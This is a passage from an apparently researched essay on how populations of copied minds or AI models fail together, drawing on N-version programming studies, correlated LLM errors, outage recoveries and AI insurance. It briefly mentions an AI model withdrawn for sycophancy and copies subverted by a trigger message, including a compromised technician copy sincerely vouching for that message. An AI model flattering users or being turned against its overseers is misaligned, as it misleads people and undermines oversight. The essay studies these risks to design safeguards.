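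The best-known test of that assumption is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether an object was a threat. The students worked from the same specification and agreed not to discuss it with each other. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the testing would not filter out the same faults from every program.

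Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million further random inputs and compared their outputs with those of another version that had already passed several million tests. Six programs never failed, and each of the other 21 failed on less than 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed together. Even if each of the 21 had failed on a full 1% of inputs, eight independent failures would have coincided in only about one such experiment in 55,000.

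Some proponents of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of describing it inaccurately. The main result has held up well. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), replacing the students with AI agents and using 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the first 200 tests. At least two of these programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

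Most of the faulty programs made the same geometry mistake. They checked whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size by calculating the circle that passes through all three, though a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. But one bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs, accounted for more than half of the single-program average, and the other 47 programs averaged about 173. So voting was very good at removing errors peculiar to one program but removed fewer of the errors that programs shared. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

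### Why separate work produces the same failures

The students could fail together without copying each other. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that this can happen simply because some inputs are harder than others.

Imagine every program that a certain population of programmers might write for a job. For any input x, let θ(x) be the share of those programs that fail on it. If an operator picks two programs at random, the choice of one has no influence on the choice of the other, so the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)². The chance that both fail on a random input is the average of θ² over all inputs. If p is the average of θ, which is the failure rate of a typical program, then by the definition of variance

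chance that both fail = p² + the variance of θ

If two programs failed independently, both would fail on a random input with probability p², where p is the probability that either one fails on its own. The actual probability is p² plus the variance in failure probability across inputs. That variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice two programs will fail together more often than independence predicts, even if their authors worked separately.

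Suppose 10% of inputs are hard and each program independently fails on 10% of those, while the rest never cause a failure. A single program then fails on 1% of all inputs. If their failures were independent overall, two programs would fail together on 0.01% of inputs. But both fail on 1% of the hard inputs, which is 0.1% of all inputs and ten times the prediction. Three programs fail together a hundred times as often as predicted. The correlation between two programs is only about 0.09, so even a weak correlation can make a backup much less valuable than it looks.

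The same reasoning applies to minds if x is a situation and θ(x) is the share of possible templates that would fail in it. It also shows that voting does harm when more than half of the templates would fail. If a swindle fools 60% of people, a random person falls for it 60% of the time, a majority of three random people about 65% of the time, and a majority of eleven about 75%.

An operator can do better by choosing templates from populations that find different things hard. Littlewood and Miller extended the model to programs produced by two different processes, such as two programming languages. If the processes have average failure rates p and r, the chance that a program from each will fail together is pr plus the covariance of their difficulties. This covariance is positive when the same inputs tend to be hard for both, but unlike a variance, it can also be negative. If situations that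 are hard for one kind of mind tend to be easy for the other, a mixed pair will fail together less often than two independent minds would.

In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) took thousands of programs that people had submitted to a contest site and had 14 AI models write programs for the same three tasks. They counted a pair as failing only if both programs gave a wrong answer. On one task, using programs that each failed on one test in 10,000 on average, pairing two human programs cut the failure rate by a factor of 168, pairing two AI programs by about 3,340, and pairing a human program with an AI one by 6,342. If the programs had failed independently, the factor would have been 10,000. Some other mixed groups on the same task failed less often than independence would predict.

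This is encouraging for an operator who could staff a job with both emulations and AI models, but the sizes of the gains are much less certain. On another task, with programs that failed on one test in 100,000, mixed pairs cut failures by a factor of only 407, while independent failures would have given a factor of 100,000. Many of the programs were also perfect, so a few faulty ones can change these ratios a lot. The human programs also came from thousands of people, whereas a clan consists of copies of one person.

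### Do different AI models make the same errors?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of whether different models make the same mistakes. On a multiple-choice test taken by 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices would have matched a third of the time. On another test, taken by 349 models, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Wrong answers matched more often between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

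According to Ghanem, another 2025 study, by Goel and colleagues, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. This may be because progress removes the errors unique to each model faster than the errors they all share, as *Three Ceilings* (2026) assumes. If so, better models would fail together less often, but a larger share of their remaining failures would be joint.

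Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite trend in programming. They had 12 models write solutions to 224 contest problems and examined which tests each solution failed. The stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, apparently because weak models all made the same simple mistakes, such as choosing a method that was too slow for large inputs. Kim and colleagues counted matching wrong answers, while Nogueira's study counted failures on the same test, even if the wrong outputs differed. Nogueira's study also left out the largest models of its time, so it is weak evidence that the most capable models are diverse.

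Choosing a different model was still the most useful kind of diversity in that study. When five programs voted, groups drawn from different models got 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and groups from one model got 24%. But failures overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as those at the limits of what the problem allowed, where an operator most wants a second opinion. Even the strongest pair of models, at 97% reliability, did slightly worse than the better of the two alone.

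The correlation between the same two families of models can also vary widely from task to task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts on 568 questions and found a correlation of 0.74 between the errors of Claude and Gemini. The average across three companies' models was 0.77, while the correlation between human forecasters is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored models on 62 other tasks and found a correlation of 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, although a group of other leading models averaged 0.90. An operator would have to measure the correlation on the work the copies will do.

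A second template may also be worth less than its lower correlation suggests. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use an exact formula for how often two minds with error rates p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ are both wrong:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Researchers tested 15 models by reading each one's judgment of a claim from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method of reading the models it rose slightly. A less similar model can bring little benefit if it makes more errors. For example, two models that are each wrong 20% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.36, are both wrong 9.8% of the time. Replacing one with a less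 similar model that is wrong 25% of the time, with a correlation of 0.26, lowers that only to 9.5%.

These studies all measure ordinary mistakes, and attacks may transfer differently. The Go attacks rarely worked on a second program until a person adapted them.

### Several templates in the running example

In the running example, splitting the billion copies equally between two independent templates cuts the annual chance of losing everyone from 1 in 200 to 1 in 40,000. If one template fails in 40% of the cases where the other does, the chance is 0.5% × 40%, or 1 in 500. The second template then reduces the risk by a factor of only 2.5, compared with 200 if the templates are independent.

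The table also covers ten templates. Its last row assumes that 40% of each template's failures come from a flaw common to all ten.

| Templates | Chance a year that at least one fails | Chance a year that all fail | Average loss in the worst 1% of years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.5% | 1 in 200 | 51% |
| Two, independent | 1.0% | 1 in 40,000 | 51% |
| Two, with 40% transfer | 0.8% | 1 in 500 | 51% |
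| Ten, independent | 4.9% | practically never | 12% |
| Ten, with a common flaw | 3.2% | 1 in 500 | 29% |

Adding a second template doesn't change the average loss in the worst 1% of years. With one template, the worst 100 of 10,000 years are about 50 disasters and 50 ordinary years. With two independent templates, they are about 100 bad years with losses of 51% each, though no single year is likely to be as bad as before. The average loss in the worst 0.5% of years does fall, from 101% to 51%, so the choice of cutoff can hide the whole benefit of a second template.

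With ten independent templates, about 490 of the 10,000 years contain a failure, but in most of these the loss is only 11%. Two or more templates fail in about eleven of the years, and the average loss in the worst 100 years is 12%. A flaw shared by all ten templates removes much of this benefit, because the chance that they all fail stays at 1 in 500, and adding a hundred more templates with the same flaw would not lower it. Nagaraj and Lee similarly conclude that reducing this kind of risk requires less dependence on any one model, so an operator should check what the templates have in common before relying on how many there are.

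Nobody could confirm the figure of 1 in 40,000 by observation, because an operator would need about 120,000 years without a joint failure to be 95% confident that the rate was below it. Butler and Finelli made the same objection to separately written programs in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that experiments cannot establish independence at very low failure rates, and that the other grounds for assuming it were too weak. Planning with the 1 in 500 figure would be safer unless there is good evidence that the templates share very little.

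### All of the groups or any one of them

Schneier's objection to mixed networks also applies to templates, because the chance that at least one fails in a given year rises from 0.5% with one template to 4.9% with ten. Whether that matters depends on how many of the groups a task needs.

If every copy knows the same secret, every group has to resist attack, because a breach of any one group exposes it. In that case, each group should know only the secrets it needs, or only copies of one well-tested template should guard them. At the other extreme, if any one group can keep a hospital ward open, the ward closes only if every group fails.

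Many tasks fall in between, and for these two templates can be worse than one. Suppose a service collapses if it loses more than 20% of its staff. With one template, it has a 0.5% chance of collapse each year. With two equal, independent groups, losing either one causes collapse, so the chance rises to 1%. With ten such groups, the service survives the loss of any two, and the chance falls to about 1 in 68,000. An operator who tried two templates and saw more outages might wrongly conclude that diversity does not work.

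When the groups give advice, it is also hard to benefit from any one member being right, because someone has to pick out the right answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions, and at least one model was right on 98.4% of them. The best single model scored 90.5%, but a majority vote scored only 84.3%, because models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer. Chen tried four ways of predicting which of 15 models to trust on each question, and none captured more than about a tenth of the possible gain. Having one right answer among many is most useful when answers are easy to check, as when a computer program has to pass a test.

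Where a wrong action is worse than no action, an operator can require two templates to agree before acting. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. If two templates are each wrong 1% of the time, independently, they will disagree and stop the work about 2% of the time but agree on a wrong action at most 0.01% of the time. This method is less suitable where stopping is itself dangerous, as it is halfway through surgery.

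The arrangement of the groups also matters. Suppose each product passes through two steps, and a failure at either stops production. If one template staffs the first step in every factory and another staffs the second, all production stops when either template fails, which has a 1% chance of happening each year. If each factory instead uses one template for both steps, and half the factories use each template, the failure of one template stops only half the factories. But if one step checks the other's work, the operator should still use a different template for each.

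## Restoring the population after a shared failure

Even an operator with several templates may lose hundreds of millions of copies if one template fails. Unlike human casualties, these copies can be restarted from a saved state. How much this helps depends on what caused the failure and who is left to restart them.

### The order of work

The operator should first stop further exposure by cutting off incoming messages and contact between copies. It should also pause copies that still seem healthy, since they may not have met the trigger yet. This can be quick if there is a way to switch off the affected part. In June 2025, a policy entry with blank fields crashed a program that Google's cloud services use to check quotas. According to Google's incident report, which the software company Ventrata reproduced for its customers, engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had disabled the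 faulty part everywhere within 40.

Next, defenders can rewind a copy to a state saved before the failure, just as attackers can, and use it to identify the trigger. Suppose a copy failed after reading a thousand messages. A technician restores it and shows it half of them. If it fails again, the trigger is in that half, and if not, it is in the other. Ten rounds narrow a thousand messages down to one, provided that one message is enough to cause the failure. About five of those rounds will make the copy break down again, which is a serious drawback if the copy is an em. It may be kinder to ask a copy saved just before the failure what was on its mind. Hanson suggests a similar use of archived copies in legal disputes, where they could clarify what an em knew or intended.

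Then the operator repairs the template, tests the repair and restarts the copies in groups. The tests should include variations on the trigger, because the Go programs that learned to resist one attack kept losing to similar attacks.

If an update caused the failure, the operator can restore service by returning to the earlier version, which lacks the flaw, and finish the repair afterward. OpenAI did this with its sycophantic model, withdrawing it before working on the training methods. If the flaw was in the template all along, the earlier version has it too, and restarting before anyone has identified the trigger risks repeating the failure.

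### Why backups protect less than they seem to

Backups are very good protection against independent accidents. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, consider N copies that each have a chance µ of being destroyed in some period. If their fates are independent, the chance of losing all of them is µᴺ. With ten copies and a 1% chance each, that is one in a hundred billion billion. If a fraction r of the copies always share the same fate, the chance becomes

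µ^(1 + (1 − r)N)

If five of ten copies always survive or fail together, the ten give only as much protection as six independent copies, and if all ten do, they give no more than one. Sandberg and Armstrong expect that, in practice, risks that affect every copy identically will dominate.

A shared failure will often leave the archived copies intact, but every copy has the flaw that caused the failure. If the trigger is still present, a restored copy fails again. This happened to Google's programs in 2025. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the faulty code had already been released region by region without trouble, because nothing had yet caused it to run. A bad data entry that triggered the fault then reached every region within seconds, and the programs crashed and restarted repeatedly. Similarly, a restored mind might find the message that disabled it still in its inbox.

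In the *Introduction* to *The Age of Em*, Hanson suggests that depressed or lovesick ems may be returned to earlier versions of themselves instead of being cured. Reverting should work for an em who fell in love with a stranger on a trip, but an em who fell in love with a coworker at the next desk may have to be reverted again within weeks.

Repeated restoration can still be a reasonable stopgap. If a trigger occurs on average ten days after each restart and restoring the copies takes two days, the population works ten days out of every twelve while technicians look for a permanent repair. But the copies would also go through the breakdown about thirty times a year.

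The damage may also be older than the latest backup. Hanson estimates that ems could afford an archive copy at least every five subjective minutes, so rollback would lose very little if people noticed every failure immediately. If the damage began 30 subjective days before anyone noticed, the operator would have to go back past 8,640 saved states. Repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range would find the last good state in about 14 tests, but only if the test can recognize the damage before it causes a failure.

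Restoring the population also requires that the old archives still exist. The software developer Bruce Momjian, in slides on archiving, asks how the cost of keeping old backups compares with the cost of a loss that people detect only after those backups are gone. An operator could compromise by keeping every five-minute archive for a day, one an hour for a month and one a day for a year. That comes to fewer than 1,400 archives, compared with about 105,000 if the operator kept them all for the year. If someone planted the flaw before the copying began, though, every archive of every copy contains it.

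Restoring a population of a billion to its state 30 days earlier would erase about 82 million copy-years of experience, eight times what the running example loses in an ordinary year. Much of the work would survive in files and finished buildings, but an engineer would no longer remember why she changed a design, and a nurse would not recognize patients who remember him well. Hanson, quoted in Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, thinks deleting a copy made a few hours ago would usually be a small loss. So rollback loses little where most workers last a day, but a lot where the work depends on long relationships. Written notes would reduce the loss, but they may contain the trigger for the failure.

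### One repair for every copy

Uniformity is an advantage once someone has found a repair, because every copy can use the same one. Suppose a thousand experts need a year to find and test a repair. For a billion copies of one template, that is about half a minute of expert time per copy. If the population came from a thousand templates that each needed a separate repair of the same difficulty, the repairs would take nearly nine hours of expert time per copy. A repair can be sent out from one place only if the copies can still receive it. After the CrowdStrike outage, technicians had to repair many crashed machines by hand.

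The operator can keep the copies' memories by making the same edit to each copy's latest undamaged state, instead of restarting them all from a repaired template. But the copies have different histories, so an edit that works on the template may not work in all billion of them, and a trial on a few hundred could miss a rare problem.

A bad repair also reaches every copy, so the operator should keep the unrepaired states. It might also leave a tenth of the population unrepaired for several months, behind a filter that blocks the known trigger. If the repair turns out to cause a slow decline, those 100 million copies will have escaped it. While unrepaired, they remain exposed to new versions of the trigger, so this approach makes more sense after a rare accident than when an attacker is still active.

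### How a power grid starts from nothing

Electricity grids are a well-documented case of a large system that has to restart itself. On April 28, 2025, the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than 90 seconds, and more than 50 million people lost power, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Most power stations need electricity for their pumps and controls before they can generate any, so grid operators rely on black-start units, which can start without an outside supply, to restart the grid.

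Portugal had contracts with two such plants. *The Iberian Peninsula Power Grid Blackout*, by the Portuguese research institute INESC TEC, describes how engineers built a small separate grid around each one and reconnected customers a little at a time. The first steps were about 5 megawatts each, less than a thousandth of the 5,800 megawatts Portugal had been consuming. Later steps were 10 and then 30 megawatts. Supply has to match demand at every moment, so adding customers too quickly can bring the small grid down again, which happened during this restart.

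Power Magazine and the timeline in *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* give these times.

| Time since the collapse | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 minutes | A line from France supplies power to Spain again |
| 3 hours 38 minutes | First Portuguese black-start plant is running |
| 4 hours 53 minutes | Second Portuguese black-start plant is running |
| 6 hours 3 minutes | Portugal reconnects to Spain |
| 11 hours 49 minutes | Portugal's grid is fully back |
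| About 15½ hours | Spain's transmission grid is fully back |

The IEA, an intergovernmental energy agency, credits the grid links to France and Morocco with speeding up Spain's recovery considerably. Several Spanish regions, including Galicia and Andalusia, could not be restarted from within, and operators had to power them from neighboring regions. Some black-start units, which are designed to start without power from the grid, did not start when needed, as heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* also notes, and power companies lost voice contact with each other. The expert panel that investigated the blackout recommended realistic black-start tests every three years and at least 24 hours of communications that don't depend on public telephone networks.

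A workforce of copies could have the same circular dependency. If copies of one template run the power stations, data centers and login service, each of these may need the others before it can restart. Someone outside the circle has to be able to start one of them. The comparison is weaker on how many copies to restart at each step, because minds don't have to balance supply and demand from moment to moment, but there are other reasons not to restart a billion copies at once.

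### Restarting too fast

In October 2025, engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, fixed the original cause of an outage in under three hours and then needed more than eleven hours to get everything working normally. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains why. The outage had cut off a database used by the system that manages Amazon's physical servers. When the database came back at 2:25 a.m., that system tried to renew contact with all the servers it had lost. There were so many that attempts expired before they could finish, and the retries lengthened the queue. The engineers had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. they limited incoming work and began restarting parts of the management system, which cleared the queue.

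A backlog of network settings then delayed new virtual machines until 10:36. Automatic health checks tested some of these machines before their settings arrived, and took working equipment out of service. Google's restart had a similar problem in its larger regions, where programs restarting together overloaded the database they depended on.

Copies that have been off for three days would return to a backlog of messages, many of them from customers who wrote twice. The operator should screen these messages for the trigger and release them slowly. Health checks should also allow for some confusion, or they may remove copies that only need an hour to learn what has happened.

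A partly restored system can also be too weak to survive an ordinary disturbance. Cuba's grid failed completely on the night of August 2, 2026, and again about 18 hours later while workers were restoring it. *Cuba hit by another nationwide blackout* (杨, 2026) reports that the national utility blamed the weather's effect on the generators running at the time. The grid was already in poor condition, so the restart was probably not the only reason. After an earlier collapse in March, operators set up small local systems in several places, and the first 72,000 customers to get power back in Havana included five hospitals, according to Fortune (2026). It would be sensible for the first groups of restored copies to include those that run hospitals, communications and the restart itself.

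Suppose the operator restarts a thousand copies and multiplies the number by ten each day if they stay well. The full billion are running on the seventh day, and the population has lost about 5.9 days of output to the delay. If a failed restart would lose a year's output, as a shared failure does in the running example, going slowly is worth it when the chance of a failed restart is above about 1.6%. This assumes that any problem shows within a day of a copy's restart.

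### When the technicians are copies too

If copies of one template do most of the work, the technicians who repair failed copies may come from that template too. Some of these technicians will have failed themselves. Others will seem fine but have the same flaw, and they will need to study what triggers it. If the trigger is a persuasive message, a technician persuaded by it could sincerely report that nothing is wrong with the message.

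Sandberg and Armstrong note that the system that detects and replaces lost copies can itself contain errors, so they recommend using several independent systems. The AWS outage shows how easily redundant repair systems can fail to be independent. AWS ran three instances of a program that kept a directory of network addresses up to date, each in a separate zone. One instance fell behind and applied an outdated plan. Another then deleted that plan because it was old, which left a directory entry empty, and after that none of the three could apply a new plan. People had to correct the directory by hand, and they had to repair some of their internal tools before much of the recovery could proceed.

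Hanson describes an arrangement that might let copies of the failed template help safely. Two short-lived copies go into a sealed "safe" that sends out a single bit, yes or no. A copy could read a suspect message inside the safe and answer whether it was harmful, but couldn't pass on the message's argument. The answer could still be wrong, so someone with a different mind would have to check it.

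The investigation of the Iberian blackout suggests how to divide the work of restoring the population. According to *28 April 2025 Blackout*, by the European grid operators' association ENTSO-E, the panel's leaders were an Austrian and a Hungarian from grid companies that the blackout had not directly affected. Engineers from the Spanish and Portuguese companies also took part. Similarly, copies of the failed template could explain how their mind works and what the failure felt like, while minds from another template decide on the repair and approve the restart.

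Humans could also fill that role. They are slow compared with ems running at a thousand times human speed, but paused copies don't experience the wait. The bigger problem is that few humans may still know how to do the technical work after copies have done all of it for a generation.

### What a reserve needs

A reserve is a group of minds kept apart from the main population so that it can take over if that population fails. It should come from a different template, but that template may have the same flaw, so the reserve also has to avoid whatever triggers the failure.

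Isolating the reserve copies from outside material helps protect them from a shared failure, but they need such material to keep their skills current. One way to manage this is to give them news, software and training material 30 days late. If something in it triggers a failure within 30 days, the main population will show the effect first, and the reserve can discard the material before using it. The reserve will always be a month out of date, which matters little for running a power station but would make it much less effective at stopping a new kind of fraud.

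Drills are the only good evidence that a reserve would work. Digital Substation reports that the Iberian panel wanted black-start tests repeated every three years and after significant changes to a plant's control or protection systems. For ems running a thousand times faster than humans, three calendar years would be three thousand years of experience, so it is better to schedule drills by changes in the work than by the calendar. A drill should cut the reserve off from every service the main population runs and have it restart some copies from the archives.

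The reserve also needs the authority to act and the means to use that authority. For about an hour and a half during the AWS outage, some customers could not sign in to the console they use to control their own systems. A reserve with full legal authority would also be locked out if it had to sign in through a service staffed by the failed copies. It needs its own credentials and communications, and direct access to the archives and hardware.

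Whoever controls the reserve could abuse these powers by faking an emergency to shut down the main population. To reduce this risk, the operator can require a human to confirm each takeover and let the reserve's powers expire after a few days unless someone renews them. The reserve can also be small at first, because pausing the failed copies frees their hardware, and a few thousand reserve minds with the right skills could be copied onto it within hours or days. The operator would then rely on a billion copies of a template that had never worked at that scale, so these copies should start in groups too.

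## Insuring and pricing shared failure

Even if a population is running again within weeks, its owner loses the output of those weeks and may owe damages to customers. Owners normally insure against such losses. Insurers' ability to sell them enough cover depends on *accumulation risk*, an insurer's exposure to many claims from one event.

### Why more customers stop helping

An insurer collects a premium from every customer and pays the few who suffer a loss. To pay claims in bad years, it also needs capital, which is money that investors put up and may lose. Independent losses average out as the number of customers grows, so the insurer needs less capital for each one. Suppose each customer has an independent 1% chance a year of losing a full year's output. Suppose the insurer holds enough capital to cover the gap between the average loss and the average loss in the worst 1% of years, and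 investors want a 10% annual return for the risk. The capital then adds about 0.34% of a year's output to each premium with a hundred customers, but only 0.03% with ten thousand.

Pooling risk stops working when everyone's claims arrive in the same year. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, point out that if a single loss can dwarf everything else an insurer covers, each new policy adds exposure to catastrophe faster than it adds premium. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) warns that insurers cannot rely on standard methods alone when losses have a common cause or when one firm's losses lead to another's. In a population of copies, the first case is a trigger that makes many copies fail at once, and the second is a failure that spreads from one copy to others.

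### Pricing the running example

Leaving out the insurer's running costs and profit, the premium is

average loss + 10% × (average loss in the worst 1% of years − average loss)

In the running example, the average loss is 1.5% of a year's output, and the average loss in the worst 1% of years is 51%, however many copies there are. The premium is therefore 1.5% plus a tenth of the 49.5-point difference between them, or about 6.5%. Roughly three quarters of the premium pays investors for keeping capital available to cover losses.

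| Population | Average annual loss | Average loss in the worst 1% of years | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared failure | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| One template | 1.5% | 51% | 6.5% |
| Two, independent | 1.5% | 51% | 6.5% |
| Ten, with a common flaw | 1.5% | 29% | 4.3% |
| Ten, independent | 1.5% | 12% | 2.6% |

A second template makes the policy much more reliable, though it doesn't lower the premium. With one template, the insurer owes 101% of a year's output after a shared failure and has only a little over half of that. If there are two, the failure of either one costs the insurer 51%, which it can pay. To pay in full with one template, the insurer would need capital equal to 99.5% of a year's output, and the premium would be about 11.5%.

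Capital rules could hide this problem. According to Trout and colleagues, regulators typically require enough capital to cover a once-in-200-years loss, which is how often the shared failure happens in the running example. Nobody could measure the chance precisely enough to tell whether it is just under or just over 0.5% a year, but the premium depends on which estimate the insurer uses. If the estimate is just under 0.5%, the rule requires almost no capital for the shared failure, and the insurer can charge about 1.5% for a policy that will fail in the year of the disaster. If it is just over 0.5%, the rule requires capital for the whole loss, and the premium is about 11.5%.

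The premium also depends heavily on the assumed numbers. A 0.1% chance of a shared failure gives a premium of about 2.1%, and a 1% chance gives 11.9%. If investors want a return of only 5% a year, the original 6.5% premium falls to about 4%. They might want far more in an em economy, because money held in reserve would miss the economy's growth, and Hanson expects it to double every few weeks.

Insurers have priced rare disasters with little data before. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers once estimated one serious accident in about 400 reactor-years, which a later study found to be roughly right. A government report of the time had estimated one in 20,000. But a hundred reactors add a hundred reactor-years of experience every year, while running a billion copies of one template for a year gives only one year of evidence about how often the template itself fails. Records of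 outages at cloud providers are also scarce, so *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026) used plausible figures for how far the failures coincide instead of estimating them.

A single owner of all billion copies has little reason to insure against ordinary losses, which are almost the same every year. Insurance against the shared failure alone would cost about 5.5% of output, eleven times its average payout. The owner might still buy it to avoid bankruptcy, but could reasonably spend the money on preventing the failure instead.

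### Why cyber-insurance was slow to grow

Economists studied the same problem when companies first tried to insure their computers. Cyber-insurance premiums came to only $60 million to $120 million in 2002, though worms and viruses caused about $13 billion of losses worldwide the next year. In *Cyber-Insurance Revisited*, Böhme (2005) argued that the market stayed small because a few computer systems were dominant, which made claims arrive together. He doubted that the main obstacle was a lack of data or the high likelihood of losses, since insurers had covered early satellite launches with little data and owners can insure even warships in wartime.

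In Böhme's model, the insurer adds a surcharge for capital, and customers buy only if they dislike uncertainty enough to pay it. In one case with moderately cautious customers, a loss with a 20% chance is insurable if the correlation between customers is at most 0.73. For a loss with a 1% chance, the limit is 0.04. Customers will pay a lot to avoid a likely loss, so the surcharge matters less to them.

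Copies do badly by this standard. If their ordinary troubles amount to a 1% chance of losing the whole year, the correlation between two copies' losses in the running example is about 0.33, far above the limit for such rare losses. Böhme called correlation an unrealistic measure of dependence, so the exact limits deserve little weight, but the distinction between likely and unlikely losses makes sense.

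*Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance* (Böhme and Kataria, 2006) distinguishes correlation inside a firm, which affects whether the firm wants cover, from correlation between firms, which affects what the insurer charges. An attack by an employee may disable many machines in one firm and none elsewhere, so an insurer can pool that risk across firms.

An employer who gives its copies a disastrous instruction may lose them all without affecting any other employer. A policy against that mistake should be easy to sell. A flaw in the template, however, disables every employer's copies. This is the main risk an employer with only one template needs cover for, but it is also the one its insurer can least afford to take.

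### How insurers treat AI now

Today's AI market has the concentration that worried Böhme. Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 80% of deployments use models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. A defect in one provider's model could lead to claims from thousands of otherwise unrelated businesses.

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which maintains a standard for certifying AI agents, and several of his coauthors work for insurers and brokers. They would gain from a larger market, which is a reason to be cautious about their forecast that large businesses could buy billions of dollars of AI insurance by 2030. Their account of the present market is less flattering to the industry and matches reports in the trade press.

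As of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was reportedly in policies that don't mention AI. The insurers had not priced that risk, and many probably didn't know how large it was. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, adds that not mentioning AI in policies could lead to disputed claims.

Many insurers are responding by excluding AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses from the Insurance Services Office, an industry body, to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions, and regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms, according to Trout and colleagues. In July, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described insurers as preparing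 to exclude more. According to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026), by August there were 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force, and no insurer licensed in the customer's state offered a product to replace the lost cover.

Some specialist firms sell cover for AI mistakes, with limits of up to $50 million. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that the startup Harbor raised $10 million in October 2026 to monitor companies' AI agents, block their bad decisions and cover the remaining risk. The $10 million could pay for scattered errors, but a fault in a model that all Harbor's clients use might exhaust it quickly unless Harbor passes some of the risk to others.

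### What a policy leaves out

Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by an underlying model's failure, at least for now. A business could then insure against giving its AI agents the wrong instructions, but not against a flaw in the model. For copied minds, such a policy would cover the ordinary 1% loss and exclude the shared failure.

The exclusion is also hard to enforce, because someone has to establish whether the model or its user was at fault. Trout and colleagues suggest running the same request on the model without the customer's additions. An insurer of copied minds could similarly put a new copy of the template in the situation where the working copy failed. If the new copy fails too, the template is probably at fault, and if it doesn't, the cause may be the working copy's history or chance. With an em, this test would also mean deliberately risking another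 breakdown.

Policies also need to define what counts as one event. After the attacks on the World Trade Center in 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the towers' destruction was one event or two. Suppose a harmful message disables one owner's billion copies over a week, and each loses $1,000 of work. If the policy pays at most $50 million per event and the week counts as one event, the owner recovers 5 cents per copy. If each breakdown is a separate event and the owner bears the first $10,000 of every loss, the owner recovers nothing. The policy should therefore state which failures count as one event, for example all those that start within 30 days and involve the same flaw in the template.

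Trout and colleagues list several things that already reduce correlation between AI failures. Each provider offers several families of models that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a second provider's model ready as a backup. Rapid repairs also limit how long a flaw can do harm.

Backups work well when a provider goes offline, but they help less with errors of judgment, because models from different providers often make the same mistakes. Rapid repairs also risk introducing a bad update. Trout and colleagues think accumulation risk from AI is low or manageable for now, though only with exclusions, and they expect it to grow quickly.

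### Who could carry the worst year

Trout and colleagues think private insurers could pay for a catastrophe costing tens of billions of dollars, but expect them to offer almost no cover for one above about $50 billion. If each of a billion copies produces only $1,000 of work a year, the shared failure in the running example costs $1 trillion, and someone other than private insurers would have to pay most of it.

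Owners could insure through a mutual, an insurer that belongs to its customers. American nuclear operators have one, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which supports inspections and gives discounts for good safety practice. A mutual can also ask its members for money after a disaster, which avoids the cost of holding capital beforehand. If one of ten equal templates fails for a year, the owners of the other nine could compensate its owner by each giving up about 11% of a year's output. With only two templates, the other owner would have to give up a full year's output. If all the members use the same template, its failure would leave none of them able to pay.

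Hanson expects each em clan to act as a unit of finance and liability, because its members trust each other more than family members do today. A clan would be a good insurer against its members' separate misfortunes, because it knows them well enough that a careless member would find it hard to pass as careful. But it would need cover from other clans against a shared failure, because the members who would have to pay would all have failed too.

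Catastrophe bonds raise the money from investors, who put the full sum in a trust and earn high interest, but lose some or all of the sum if a specified disaster happens. The money is already there when the disaster comes, and a simple payout condition, such as half the copies being out of action for three days, could avoid disputes about the cause. However, the trust would have to hold a full year's output of the population to cover the shared failure completely, and these bonds supply only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market. Investors would also want extra interest because they would know much less about the template than its owner does.

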